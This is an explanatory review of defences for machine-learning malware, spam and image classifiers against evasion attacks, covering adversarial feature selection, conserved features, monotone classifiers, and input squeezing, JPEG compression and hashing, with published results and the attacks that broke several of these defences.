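Engineers usually select features to save computation or avoid overfitting, so they keep the ones that best predict the label and drop any that repeat the same information. But redundant features can make a filter harder to evade. Suppose ten suspicious words nearly always appear together in spam, and a filter flags any email that contains more than five of them. A spammer whose email contains all ten has to misspell five to get through. One of the words predicts the label about as well as all ten, so a selection method might keep only that one. Accuracy on ordinary email would barely change, but the spammer would then have to misspell only one word.

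*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2016) cites several earlier studies which found that using fewer features can make a classifier easier to evade. In spam filtering, for example, a smaller dictionary may leave accuracy unchanged but make the filter much easier to evade.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for intrusion detection, where a classifier looks for attacks in network traffic records. Models with as few as 30 features matched or beat the F1 of models trained on the full set, and models with more features were easier to attack with gradient methods. The disagreement probably comes from different measures of the attacker's effort. Redundancy helps when effort is measured by the number of features changed, but not when the attacker can shift every feature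 a little. If each word in the example is a number between 0 and 1, shifting every word by 0.5 brings both the ten-word filter and the one-word filter to their boundaries. Adding features that have weight but carry little information only makes evasion easier for such an attacker.

*On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) compared four standard feature-reduction methods, using five classifiers and a dataset of advanced persistent threats (long-running, targeted intrusions) with more than 260 features. The evasion attack added the same number to every feature of every test sample. All four methods reduced the loss of accuracy for a support vector machine. Three also reduced it for a decision tree, but recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly retrains a model and discards its least important features, increased it.

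These results are hard to interpret. Adding one constant everywhere is a weak attack, and the study's "mitigation score" compares drops in accuracy instead of accuracy under attack. If an attack cut a model's accuracy from 90% to 60% before feature reduction and from 60% to 50% after it, the score would improve, even though the reduced model is less accurate both with and without the attack.

### Including evasion cost in the selection

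Zhang and colleagues propose measuring the cost of evasion while choosing the features. Let θ be a list of d zeros and ones that marks which of the d features to keep. The defender chooses m features by maximising

G(θ) + λS(θ), subject to θ₁ + … + θ_d = m.

Here G(θ) is the classifier's performance on unaltered data, measured in their experiments by accuracy. S(θ) is the smallest change that gets a malicious sample past the classifier, averaged over malicious samples. When features record only whether a word is present, S(θ) is the average number of words the attacker must change. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the defender will give up for a higher S(θ).

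There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the method adds one feature at a time:

1. Start with no features.
2. Add each unused feature to the current set in turn, train a classifier on the result, estimate G on held-out data, and attack the classifier to estimate S.
3. Divide λ by the largest S among these candidates, so that the balance between the two terms does not depend on the number of features.
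4. Keep the feature with the highest total and return to step 2 until there are m features.

A second version starts with all the features and removes them one at a time.

For a nonlinear classifier, the simulated attack in step 2 runs gradient descent twice, once from the malicious sample and once from the nearest sample that the classifier classifies as legitimate. It keeps whichever evading point is closer to the malicious sample. The attack can miss a smaller change that would also evade the classifier, in which case S overestimates security.

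The procedure is also slow. Choosing 100 features out of 500 means testing 500 + 499 + … + 401 = 45,050 candidate sets. Five-fold cross-validation trains a classifier five times per set, for a total of 225,250 training runs, each followed by attacks. But the defender can do this before deploying the filter.

A measure of security that didn't require running attacks would be much faster to compute. Earlier work proposed weight evenness, because an attacker should have to change many features if a linear classifier spreads its weight over many of them. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers and found almost no correlation between evenness and the number of changes an attacker needed. They suggest this is because evenness doesn't account for how the data are distributed.

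In their spam experiment, they began with 500 words from a public collection of about 75,000 emails and trained linear support vector machines on subsets of 100 to 400 words. With false positives fixed at 1%, ordinary and adversarial selection detected about the same amount of unaltered spam. Under attack, adversarial selection always detected significantly more, whether the attacker knew the classifier exactly or had only a substitute model trained on 500 emails. Even so, an attacker who knew which words the filter used could evade it almost every time by changing 20 words, even with only the substitute model. The method made evasion harder, but not hard enough to stop a spammer who can rewrite a few sentences.

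The PDF experiment used counts of 114 keywords, a nonlinear classifier and an attacker who could add up to 50 keywords but remove none. Adversarial selection again did better on average, but results varied so much between runs that few of the differences were statistically significant against the fully informed attacker. It mainly chose keywords that are more common in malicious files, whose counts this attacker could not lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing features for that property directly, which would make the thousands of simulated attacks unnecessary.

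Both experiments compare two ways of choosing the same number of features, so they are good evidence about which features to keep but weaker evidence that a defender should drop any.

Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, score features with less computation. They add up how much accuracy falls when they shuffle a feature's values and how little accuracy changes when they add small random noise to the feature. They then train ten classifiers on subsets chosen by these scores and answer each query with a few of them picked at random. A query-based attack succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 100% against an ordinary support vector machine and 51% against the same system without feature selection. However, the test data were 600 synthetic points with ten features. Random noise is also a poor substitute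 for an attacker who chooses the direction of each change.

### From feature vectors to working programs

With programs, unlike emails, the attacker must also turn the altered feature vector back into a file that runs. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) contrast realizable attacks with feature-space attacks in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. Realizable attacks must preserve the object's malicious function. In feature-space attacks, the attacker edits the feature values directly, and the size of the edit is used as a proxy for its difficulty.

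Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a realizable attack on a given object can exist only if some feature vector evades the classifier and satisfies the constraints on the features. They also prove that such a vector guarantees a realizable attack if the attacker can produce every permitted change in the features by changing the object, as with the pixels of an image.

A defender who rules out every evading feature vector therefore also rules out every real attack, as long as the assumed constraints permit everything attackers can actually do. A limit on the number of changed features often fails this condition, because a real attacker's effort isn't proportional to the number of features changed.

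Pierazzi and colleagues demonstrated this on DREBIN, a linear support vector machine that detects Android malware. Its features record whether an app contains, for example, a particular permission, web address or piece of code. Its hardened version, Sec-SVM, limits the size of each weight so that the attacker has to change more features. The researchers automatically inserted code from harmless apps into malicious ones without changing what the malicious apps did. Their dataset contained about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, and they assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

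Every malicious app evaded both detectors, excluding apps on which the code-editing tool crashed. Evading Sec-SVM required adding more features, but this took little extra work because one piece of inserted code can add many features. Statistics of the altered apps were similar for the two detectors and mostly within the normal range for harmless apps. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting changed features had overestimated the robustness of Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM's even weights also reduced detection. Before any attack, it detected 4,108 of 5,952 malicious test apps, compared with 5,330 for DREBIN.

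Some recent studies test both feature-space attacks, which alter the features directly, and attacks that alter the apps themselves, while others test only one kind. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an Android competition with a track for each, where the feature-space attack alters up to 100 features. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) uses only feature-space attacks, partly because they are easier to control.

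In intrusion detection, *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) moves 23 of 29 traffic features towards their average for harmless traffic and holds the other six fixed. It acknowledges that the result may not be traffic an attacker could send. It also warns that a model that labels everything as an attack would score well on such a test. The Android competition prevents this by excluding any detector that flags more than 1% of harmless apps.

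### Conserved features

Tong and colleagues tested whether training against feature-space attacks protects a detector from real attacks. They used four PDF malware detectors, all support vector machines. Two of them, SL2013 and Hidost, record whether a file contains particular structural paths, such as /OpenAction/JS, which lead from the root of the document to an object inside it. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of the file's content and metadata. One version uses numerical values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

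Their main realizable attack was EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF over many generations. It opens the variants in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to check that they are still malicious, and uses the detector's scores to choose which to develop further.

The researchers also looked for conserved features, which an attacker cannot change on their own without breaking the malicious function. They found them by experiment:

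1. Delete each object from a malicious PDF in turn and open the result in the sandbox. If the file is still malicious, the corresponding feature is not conserved.
2. Replace each remaining object with one from a harmless PDF and test again. If the file is still malicious, the feature is not conserved.
3. Combine the results from many files, dropping any feature that was not conserved in at least three times as many files as it was conserved in.

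This left 8 of the 6,087 features in SL2013, 7 of 961 in Hidost and 4 of 135 in the binary version of PDFRate. Several are involved in running embedded JavaScript. Others, such as /Pages, also occur in harmless files.

Ordinary feature selection does not reliably find conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to reduce SL2013 to eight features, only three of them were conserved, and the method had to keep 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones. It favours features that distinguish malicious files in the training data, and these often reflect things attackers did not bother to change. For example, whether a PDF names an author may be a useful clue, but an attacker can easily add a name.

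A version of SL2013 that used only the eight conserved features withstood EvadeML on all 100 malicious test files. But it was a poor filter even without an attack, missing 11% of malicious files at a setting that wrongly flagged 4% of harmless ones. Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and used adversarial training in which the simulated feature-space attacker could not change the conserved ones. The table gives the percentage of the 100 test files for which EvadeML failed to evade each detector.

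| Detector | Original | Trained on feature-space attacks | Trained on feature-space attacks, conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 100% | Not applicable | 96% |
| PDFRate, binary | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

For the two detectors based on file structure, ordinary feature-space training gave only partial protection, and holding the conserved features fixed during training provided most or all of the missing protection. A likely reason is that an unrestricted simulated attacker deletes the features that malware needs to function, so the classifier learns not to rely on them.

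Training SL2013 on EvadeML appears to work best only because EvadeML was also used for testing. Against MalGAN, an attack that uses a neural network to choose features to add, detectors trained on EvadeML caught none of the altered files in most cases, while those trained with conserved features fixed caught all of them. A feature-space attacker is less realistic than EvadeML but tries a wider range of changes, which seems to make it better for training.

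Attackers can still defeat conserved features. One attack exploited a flaw in how an implementation of PDFRate extracts its features, and every altered file evaded the classifier that used only conserved features. The adversarially trained version, with the same features held fixed, still caught 98%. Another attack placed the JavaScript at paths that SL2013 and Hidost did not record. The sandbox experiments identify only what known malware needs among the paths or keywords that a particular detector extracts.

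Adversarial training can also increase false alarms. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) cites earlier work in which retraining on files modified to evade detection sharply raised the false-positive rate. In the experiments by Tong and colleagues, feature-space training reduced malware detection at very low false-positive rates, and holding the conserved features fixed made the reduction smaller.

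### Monotone classifiers

Many features are hard to change in only one direction. A malware author can easily make a program open more files, but may not be able to stop it opening the ones it needs. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a defence on this asymmetry. A classifier f is monotone if raising any feature never lowers its output:

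if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Suppose a monotone classifier f flags a file x, and the attacker can only increase feature values. Any file x′ the attacker produces from x then satisfies x ≤ x′, so f(x′) is at least f(x) and the classifier flags x′ too. This holds however many features the attacker increases, even if the attacker knows every parameter. A linear classifier is monotone if none of its weights is negative. Incer and colleagues used a large collection of decision trees, trained under a constraint that makes their combined score monotone.

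The guarantee depends on choosing features that attackers can easily change in at most one direction. Incer and colleagues reviewed 13 categories of features from an earlier Windows malware detector and kept all or part of eight, which reduced the number of features from 200,000 to about 100,000. They dropped network addresses, for instance, because an attacker can use a different server.

They redefined other features to make them suitable:

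- A trusted digital signature is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so they set the feature to 1 when the signature is missing.
- Switching from one packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) to another would lower one feature and raise another, so they used a single feature for the presence of any packer.
- They replaced the number of files a program opens with a series of yes-or-no features, such as "at least 32".

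Incer and colleagues tested the monotone classifier on more than a million programs submitted to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, between 2011 and 2014. In the more realistic of their tests, they trained it on scans from before a given date and tested it on later ones. Over five such dates, it detected 61.9% of malware with 1.0% false positives, while an ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6% with 0.9%. They call the difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". It combines the effects of dropping features and of the monotonicity constraint, which the experiment does not separate.

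Some loss of accuracy is to be expected, because a monotone classifier cannot treat any addition as evidence that a file is harmless. If a legitimate program does many things that malware also does, nothing else it contains can lower its score. The defender then has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms rare, and so misses more malware.

One way to recover most of the loss is to flag a file if either an ordinary or a monotone classifier flags it. In one test, Incer and colleagues combined a monotone classifier that detected 56% of malware with an ordinary one that detected 69%. Together they detected 73% with about 1% false positives, close to the 74% that the ordinary classifier detected alone at the same false positive rate. An attacker who can only add features cannot hide the malware that the monotone classifier detects, but may be able to hide the 17% that only the ordinary classifier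 detects.

Microsoft adopted this arrangement when it added monotone models to its antivirus service in late 2018. The monotone models detected less malware overall than its ordinary models, so the company ran both together. One monotone model blocked malware that every other model missed, on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

More recent work has tried to eliminate the loss of accuracy. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, observe that linear classifiers and simple neural networks add up the contributions of all the features in an app. If the malicious features contribute 3 and the attacker adds twenty harmless ones that contribute −0.2 each, the total drops to −1. Their detector, MalSets, takes the maximum instead, which stays at 3 in this example. More precisely, it converts each feature into a list of numbers and takes the largest value at each position,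 which added features can raise but never lower. It then passes these maxima to a monotone classifier.

MalSets also uses a language model to read features as text, so it can use features that did not exist when it was trained. In the Android dataset that Herzog and colleagues used, 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year, and a detector with a fixed feature list would ignore them. Over a 30-month test, none of five families of attack, including white-box ones, evaded MalSets. Under attack, it had the highest F1 of all the detectors, and it was also among the best on unaltered apps. This suggests that much of the earlier loss came from how detectors represented features rather than from monotonicity itself.

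*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same principle to logs of a running program's behaviour, so new lines can only increase the estimated probability that the program is malicious. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any robust detector can be broken down into a feature mapping followed by a monotone classifier.

None of this protects against removals. For example, an attacker who writes a replacement for an imported library function can delete the import and lower that feature's value. Incer and colleagues judged that such changes take a lot of effort but did not measure how much. For the same reason, the defence does not stop substitutions unless the defender has merged the alternatives into one feature, as with the packers. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can remove or obfuscate features in Android apps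 but do not test this.

The guarantee also covers only files that the classifier originally flagged. Pierazzi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could insert a small amount of malicious code into a harmless app. Because the harmless app has a low score, monotonicity does not ensure that the combined app will have a high one.

Judgements about which features are hard to change can be wrong. Incer and colleagues assumed that malware authors could not obtain a trusted signature, and accepted only well-known signers that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in their training data. Microsoft reports that some attackers impersonate legitimate businesses to get trusted certificates, and that the ransomware LockerGoga was signed with one. Microsoft's monotone models therefore ignore certificates.

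## Quantising, hashing and compressing inputs

Rounding a price to the nearest pound hides small differences, so £4.60 and £5.40 both become £5. Several defences treat a classifier's input similarly. The transformation T divides the space of inputs into cells and gives every input in a cell the same output. A change that stays within a cell does not affect the classifier, but even a tiny change that crosses an edge changes T's output by a full step.

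Rounding and projection both merge different inputs, but projection has a gradient that an attacker can follow. The gradient of a rounding function is zero everywhere except at the jumps between values, where it is undefined, so an ordinary gradient attack can't move from its starting point. This made many of these defences look much stronger in early tests than they were.

### Rounding one feature, then a hundred

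Suppose T rounds a feature to the nearest tenth, and the filter flags a file if the rounded value is above 0.52. A malicious file at 0.63 rounds to 0.6, so the filter flags it. The attacker can lower the feature to 0.56 without changing the rounded value, but at 0.54 it rounds to 0.5 and the file gets through.

The pipeline's boundary is therefore at 0.55, the edge between two cells. Without rounding it would be at 0.52, so rounding makes evasion easier by reducing the change the attacker needs from 0.11 to 0.08. If the filter's threshold were 0.58, the pipeline's boundary would still be at 0.55, and rounding would make evasion harder by increasing the required change from 0.05 to 0.08. For a single feature and a fixed threshold, rounding moves the boundary by at most half a cell in either direction.

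With many features, rounding can make evasion easier for an attacker who knows where the cell edges are. Suppose the score is the sum of 100 features, whose values are spread evenly within cells of width 0.1, and the attacker has to lower the score by 2. Without rounding, the shortest successful change lowers every feature by 0.02 and has a Euclidean length of 0.2. With rounding, about 20 of the features lie within 0.02 of the edge below them. Pushing those 20 over the edge lowers each rounded value by 0.1 and the score by 2. The length of this change is at most 0.02 × √20, or about 0.09, which is less than half the length needed without rounding.

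Rounding helps when the data lie far from the cutoffs. Most pixels in MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly black or nearly white. If T rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 with a cutoff of 0.5, a change of 0.30 in either direction has no effect on pixels that started below 0.2 or above 0.8.

### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested this kind of rounding and two kinds of smoothing. To reduce a pixel value between 0 and 1 to i bits, they multiplied it by 2ⁱ − 1, rounded to a whole number and divided by 2ⁱ − 1. One smoothing method, the median filter, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The other averages similar patches from a wider area of the image.

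They first considered attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence. On MNIST, rounding to one bit raised average accuracy on attacked images from 13% to 63%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 99.4% to 99.3%. Accuracy rose from 0% to 100% against an attack that changed many pixels by a limited amount, but stayed at 0% against one that changed a few pixels by a large amount, because those changes crossed the rounding cutoff. Median filtering worked better against the second type of attack, since it removes isolated black or white dots.

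Xu and colleagues did not recommend using rounding alone. An attacker can submit an image that looks uniformly grey, with every pixel at either 0.49 or 0.51, and one-bit rounding will turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. They proposed a detector that runs the classifier on the original image and on squeezed versions of it, compares the predicted probabilities, and rejects the image if the largest difference exceeds a threshold. They chose thresholds to reject about 5% of legitimate images.

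The detector caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. None of the eleven attacks in this test was designed to evade the detector.

In the same year, He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed attacks that did. They attacked rounding and median filtering separately, and then a detector that combined the two. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the successful changes. The attacks succeeded on every image with these settings.

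| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1 bit for MNIST, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter (2 × 2 pixels) | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Detector combining both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Rounding did make the attacker use larger changes, although He and colleagues still considered them small. The median filter made little difference.

The CIFAR-10 figure for rounding, 0.945, is probably too high. An image gets past the combined detector only if the classifier gives nearly the same prediction for the original, rounded and smoothed versions, so an image that fools the detector will almost always fool rounding alone. Changes averaging 0.601 were enough to fool the detector, so fooling rounding alone should not require larger ones. The attack on rounding was crude. It searched for images that fooled the network without rounding, and kept any that happened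 to work after rounding.

Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on their own MNIST classifier with a much stricter detection threshold. It succeeded on 68% of images, but on only 1% when no pixel could change by more than 0.3. They reasonably objected that an attacker who can change an image without limit can always succeed, often with an image that no longer looks like the original. But the attack still had no gradient for the rounding step, so its failure within the 0.3 limit is weak evidence that no evading images exist within that limit.

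Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, evaded the detector by taking existing attacks and raising a setting that pushes the image further into the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, one attack evaded the detector 32% of the time at the setting Xu and colleagues had used, and 96% and 100% of the time at two progressively higher settings. The average length of the changes rose from 0.27 to 1.4 and then 2.8. The original tests had used images just past the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance from squeezing could move them back across it.

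The detector therefore makes attackers need somewhat larger changes, particularly on MNIST. One attack that Sharma and Chen tried, which limits the largest change to any pixel, reached 100% success there only when it changed pixels by up to 0.9, enough to visibly distort the digits.

### Approximating the missing gradient

BPDA gives the attacker a more systematic way through a step function. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced it for defences whose gradients are missing or useless. The attacker first chooses a smooth function that resembles T, and then repeats these steps:

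1. Apply the real T to the current input x and classify the result. This gives the pipeline's true score.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier g at the point T(x). This is usually easy, because g is an ordinary neural network.
3. Carry that gradient back to x through the smooth function instead of through T.
4. Take a small step that lowers the score, bring x back within the perturbation budget if necessary, and return to step 1.

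When T changes its input only slightly, as rounding and compression do, the identity function is often a good enough substitute. Its derivative is 1, so step 3 leaves the gradient unchanged. In symbols, the attacker uses

∇ₓ g(T(x)) ≈ ∇g(z) at z = T(x).

The file at 0.63 rounds to 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.52 its score, T(x) − 0.52, is 0.08. The true gradient is zero, so ordinary gradient descent leaves x unchanged. If the attacker substitutes the identity for T when computing the gradient, the gradient is 1, and they lower x. With steps of 0.05, the first takes x to 0.58, which still rounds to 0.6, so the score doesn't change. The second takes x to 0.53, which rounds to 0.5, and the score drops to −0.02.

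The attacker must keep the real T in step 1. Suppose the threshold is 0.58 and the attacker leaves out rounding. The search would stop at about 0.57, just below the threshold, but the real pipeline would round this up to 0.6 and flag the file. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both directions, their attacks on some defences became many times less effective or failed completely.

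BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is approximate. It can also fail if the substitute matches T poorly.

### Thermometer encoding and the 2018 study

Buckman, Roy and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding in 2018. It replaces each pixel value x with l bits, where the kth bit is 1 if x is greater than k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They wanted the encoding to break neural networks' almost linear response to their inputs, which they thought made the networks vulnerable.

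On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, they reported 50% accuracy under attack with the encoding alone and 80% when they added adversarial training. The 80% would have been a large improvement on the 47% that adversarial training achieves by itself. Their test took the defence into account, using an attack they had designed for the encoded inputs.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding with BPDA. They replaced the jump at k/l with the function min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), which is zero below k/l and rises steadily above it. (Rounding this function up gives the real encoding. The paper prints "floor", but rounding down would give zero at almost every level.) Accuracy with the encoding alone fell to 0%, and about half the perturbation budget was enough to reduce it to 1%. Adding adversarial training raised accuracy only to 30%.

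Thermometer encoding therefore made adversarial training worse, probably because the attack used in training was too weak to find many of the evading inputs, so the classifier never learned to handle them. A defence that hides gradients from attackers can also hide them from the attack used in training.

In the original results, attacks prepared on a different network, without access to the defended one, cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker who knows everything about a classifier should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the white-box attack probably missed inputs that would have fooled the classifier.

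Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of gradient masking. A single-step attack may outperform one with many steps, or random search may find evading inputs where a gradient attack finds none. The attack's success rate may stop rising as the perturbation budget grows, or stay below 100% even with no limit on the budget, when the attacker could replace the image entirely. These checks are easy to run, but a defence can pass all of them and still mask its gradients.

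*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. It distinguishes three sources: operations without a usable derivative, randomness, and long chains of computation in which gradients vanish or explode. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adopts the same definitions. Rounding and thermometer encoding belong to the first group. If such a defence is also random, attackers can combine backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) with expectation over transformation (EOT).

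The study covered nine defences from papers accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018. Each paper claimed some robustness to white-box attackers, without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, while keeping to each paper's limits on the attacker. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up.

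One of the six was a set of image transformations by Guo, Rana and colleagues, including colour-depth reduction and JPEG compression. The best of the set had kept accuracy on ImageNet above 60% under attack. BPDA with the identity function was enough to attack colour-depth reduction and JPEG compression. Using the smallest perturbation budget in the original paper, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% against the strongest defence in the set and made the classifier choose a randomly selected wrong label every time.

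The study is strong evidence that the missing gradient gave little protection, although it covers only nine papers from one conference, and four of the seven broken defences depended on randomness or generative models instead of fixed cells. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust than another if attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one but needs the same change to the input. A defender who cares how much computation an attack needs might disagree, but nine extra seconds will stop few attackers.

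### JPEG compression

JPEG is an attractive defence because nearly every device can already run it. The format discards details that people barely notice, and the changes made by an attacker are often details of that kind. Compression has these main steps:

1. Separate brightness from colour, and store the colour at lower resolution.
2. Divide the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and describe each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns.
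3. Round the strength of each pattern, using larger rounding steps for the finer patterns.

The third step removes most of the information. It is like rounding pixels, except that it rounds the strength of patterns across each block, so a faint, fine-grained change spread over a block may disappear completely.

*SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) builds a defence around compression. The researchers retrained an image classifier on pictures compressed at four quality levels, producing four models that vote on the answer. SHIELD also compresses each block of an incoming image at one of the four levels, chosen at random, before classifying it. The researchers reported that the defence eliminated up to 94% of black-box attacks and 98% of "gray-box" attacks, in which the attacker knew something about the classifier but was unaware of the defence.

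A year later, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), including several of the same researchers, reassessed SHIELD in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*. They attacked it with projected gradient descent on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, changing each pixel by up to 16 on a scale of 255. The informed attacker replaced JPEG with a smooth approximation, averaged over the four quality levels to deal with the randomness, and averaged the models' scores instead of using their vote.

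| What the attacker knows | SHIELD's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% |
| The type of network, but not the defence | 38.1% |
| The type of network and the defence, but no weights | 21.4% |
| The defence and the weights of one of the four models | 20.3% |
| Everything except the random choices | 1.7% |

Knowing that the defence used JPEG helped the attacker considerably, even without the weights. In that test, the attacker trained four substitute models on compressed images and attacked those. Cornelius and colleagues consider this attacker realistic because so few defences are known that someone could try them all.

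The defence did better at stopping attackers who wanted a particular wrong answer. An attacker with full knowledge could make SHIELD choose the label it had ranked least likely for 64% of the pictures, but an attacker without the weights never succeeded. Training the four models from scratch, instead of starting from the same network, reduced the 64% to 49% but hardly changed overall accuracy, which was 2.2%. The distinction between a particular wrong answer and any wrong answer matters for a system with many possible answers, such as face recognition. A malware filter has only two, so any error on a malicious file is the one the attacker wants.

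Cornelius also found that the original tests were flawed because SHIELD's code cropped each picture to its centre before classifying it, and the attacks did not account for this. Further experiments showed that the cropping caused a significant part of the robustness originally credited to SHIELD.

### Hashing and its collisions

Rounding is useless when a feature can only be 0 or 1, as in many malware detectors. Hashing can form cells instead, because it can give different combinations of features the same output. Ordinary cryptographic hashes are unsuitable because changing a single bit of a file produces a completely different output. A locality-sensitive hash usually gives similar inputs the same output.

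Malware analysts use a related tool, ssdeep, to recognise variants of known files. It divides a file into about 64 chunks and turns each into one character, so code added at the end leaves most characters unchanged. But any edit within a chunk can change that chunk's character. In *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note that small edits spread throughout a file evade ssdeep nearly every time, at least when the file is plain text. They also found that programs altered to evade one detector were generally poor at evading others, so ssdeep may still be useful when combined with other detectors.

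In *HashTran-DNN*, Li, Baral and colleagues (2018) put hashing in front of a neural network that detects Android malware. They used data from about 98,000 apps, roughly half of them malicious. Each app has 13,596 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests permission to send text messages.

The simplest version uses bit sampling. The defender picks K features at random, allowing repeats, and copies their values into a row. Repeating this L times produces a table of L rows, which becomes the network's input. If an attacker changes ε of the n features, the chance that one random pick misses all of them is 1 − ε/n. A row stays the same if all K picks miss, so the expected number of unchanged rows is

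L(1 − ε/n)ᴷ.

With n = 13,596, ε = 10, K = 128 and L = 256, each row has about a 0.91 chance of staying unchanged, so on average 233 of the 256 rows stay the same.

This average assumes that the attacker's choice of features is independent of the random picks. An attacker who knows the picks can choose the features that occur in the most rows. There are 128 × 256 = 32,768 picks, so a feature occurs about 2.4 times on average, but by chance about a dozen will occur nine times or more. If the attacker can change any feature, choosing ten of these would disturb roughly 80 rows instead of 23.

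The classifier's answer can change even when the count of unchanged rows is correct, because the network may give great weight to the rows that did change. In tests with these values of K and L and up to ten features changed, bit sampling alone caught 61% to 71% of altered malware, depending on the attack. This was only a modest improvement on the 51% to 58% caught by an undefended network, even though 91% of the rows were unchanged.

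The large number of picks helps explain this. Only about 9% of the features never appear in the table, and most of the others appear several times, so bit sampling loses little information and mainly copies features. It is also linear, as Li and colleagues point out, so a white-box attacker can compute gradients through it.

### Tree hashes and the autoencoder

Li and colleagues therefore designed a nonlinear hash out of decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and ends at one of several leaves. The defender builds the hash as follows:

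1. Pick m features at random and train a small tree on them to separate malicious apps from harmless ones.
2. Record which leaf an app reaches by writing 1 for that leaf and 0 for each of the others.
3. Do this for K trees to make a row, and repeat the process for L rows.

In the experiments, m was about 116, the square root of the number of features, and each tree had eight leaves, which are the cells. An app goes through only three tests on its way to a leaf, so most changes to its features don't affect which leaf it reaches. Changing the result of one of those tests can send it to another leaf.

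The collision formula poorly predicts how well this defence works. For trees, Li and colleagues require all m features to stay the same, so the exponent becomes mK. With 32 trees per row and ten changed features, the formula predicts that only about four of 64 rows stay unchanged. Yet tree hashes alone caught about 94% to 95% of the altered malware, far more than bit sampling caught, even though 91% of bit sampling's rows were expected to stay unchanged. The formula underestimates how many tree rows stay unchanged because a tree with eight leaves can test at most seven of its 116 features.

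The full system, HashTran-DNN, adds a denoising autoencoder, a network trained on inputs with random errors to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Here it reconstructs the table of hashes. It shares its first layers with the classifier, which encourages the classifier to ignore small errors as well. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original table, the system rejects the app as unlike anything in the training data. Li and colleagues set the limit so that 99.9% of ordinary apps passed.

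The system was tested on 500 malicious apps, 496 of which were successfully altered using only additions to the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. Three attacks searched for the most effective features to add, up to a limit. The fourth, mimicry, had no limit and made the malicious app resemble a harmless one as closely as possible. For each malicious app, it tried imitating 60 harmless apps and kept the version that best fooled the attacker's own classifier.

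The table gives the percentage of the 496 altered apps that each system caught. The third column shows the worst result among the three limited attacks, with up to ten features added.

| System | Accuracy on unaltered apps | Limited attacks, worst result | Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 92.5% | 51.1% | 13.0% |
| Bit sampling | 92.1% | 60.7% | 52.9% |
| Tree hashes | 91.7% | 93.6% | 74.1% |
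| Bit sampling and autoencoder | 92.3% | 89.9% | 88.3% |
| Tree hashes and autoencoder | 91.7% | 95.2% | 92.9% |
| Adversarial training | 92.2% | 98.7% | 85.4% |

Against mimicry, the best version of HashTran-DNN caught 93% of the malware, compared with 85% for adversarial training and 13% for the standard network. Another defence, which randomly discards features, caught 26%. Adversarial training did better against the limited attacks, as expected, because the defender had trained on one of them. HashTran-DNN needed no attacked examples in training, and it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

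The hashes and the autoencoder seem to help in different ways. Hashing helped less as the attacker added more features. Adding many features made an app look unusual, so the autoencoder could reject it. With bit sampling and the autoencoder, detection under one attack rose from 94% with ten added features to 100% with twenty.

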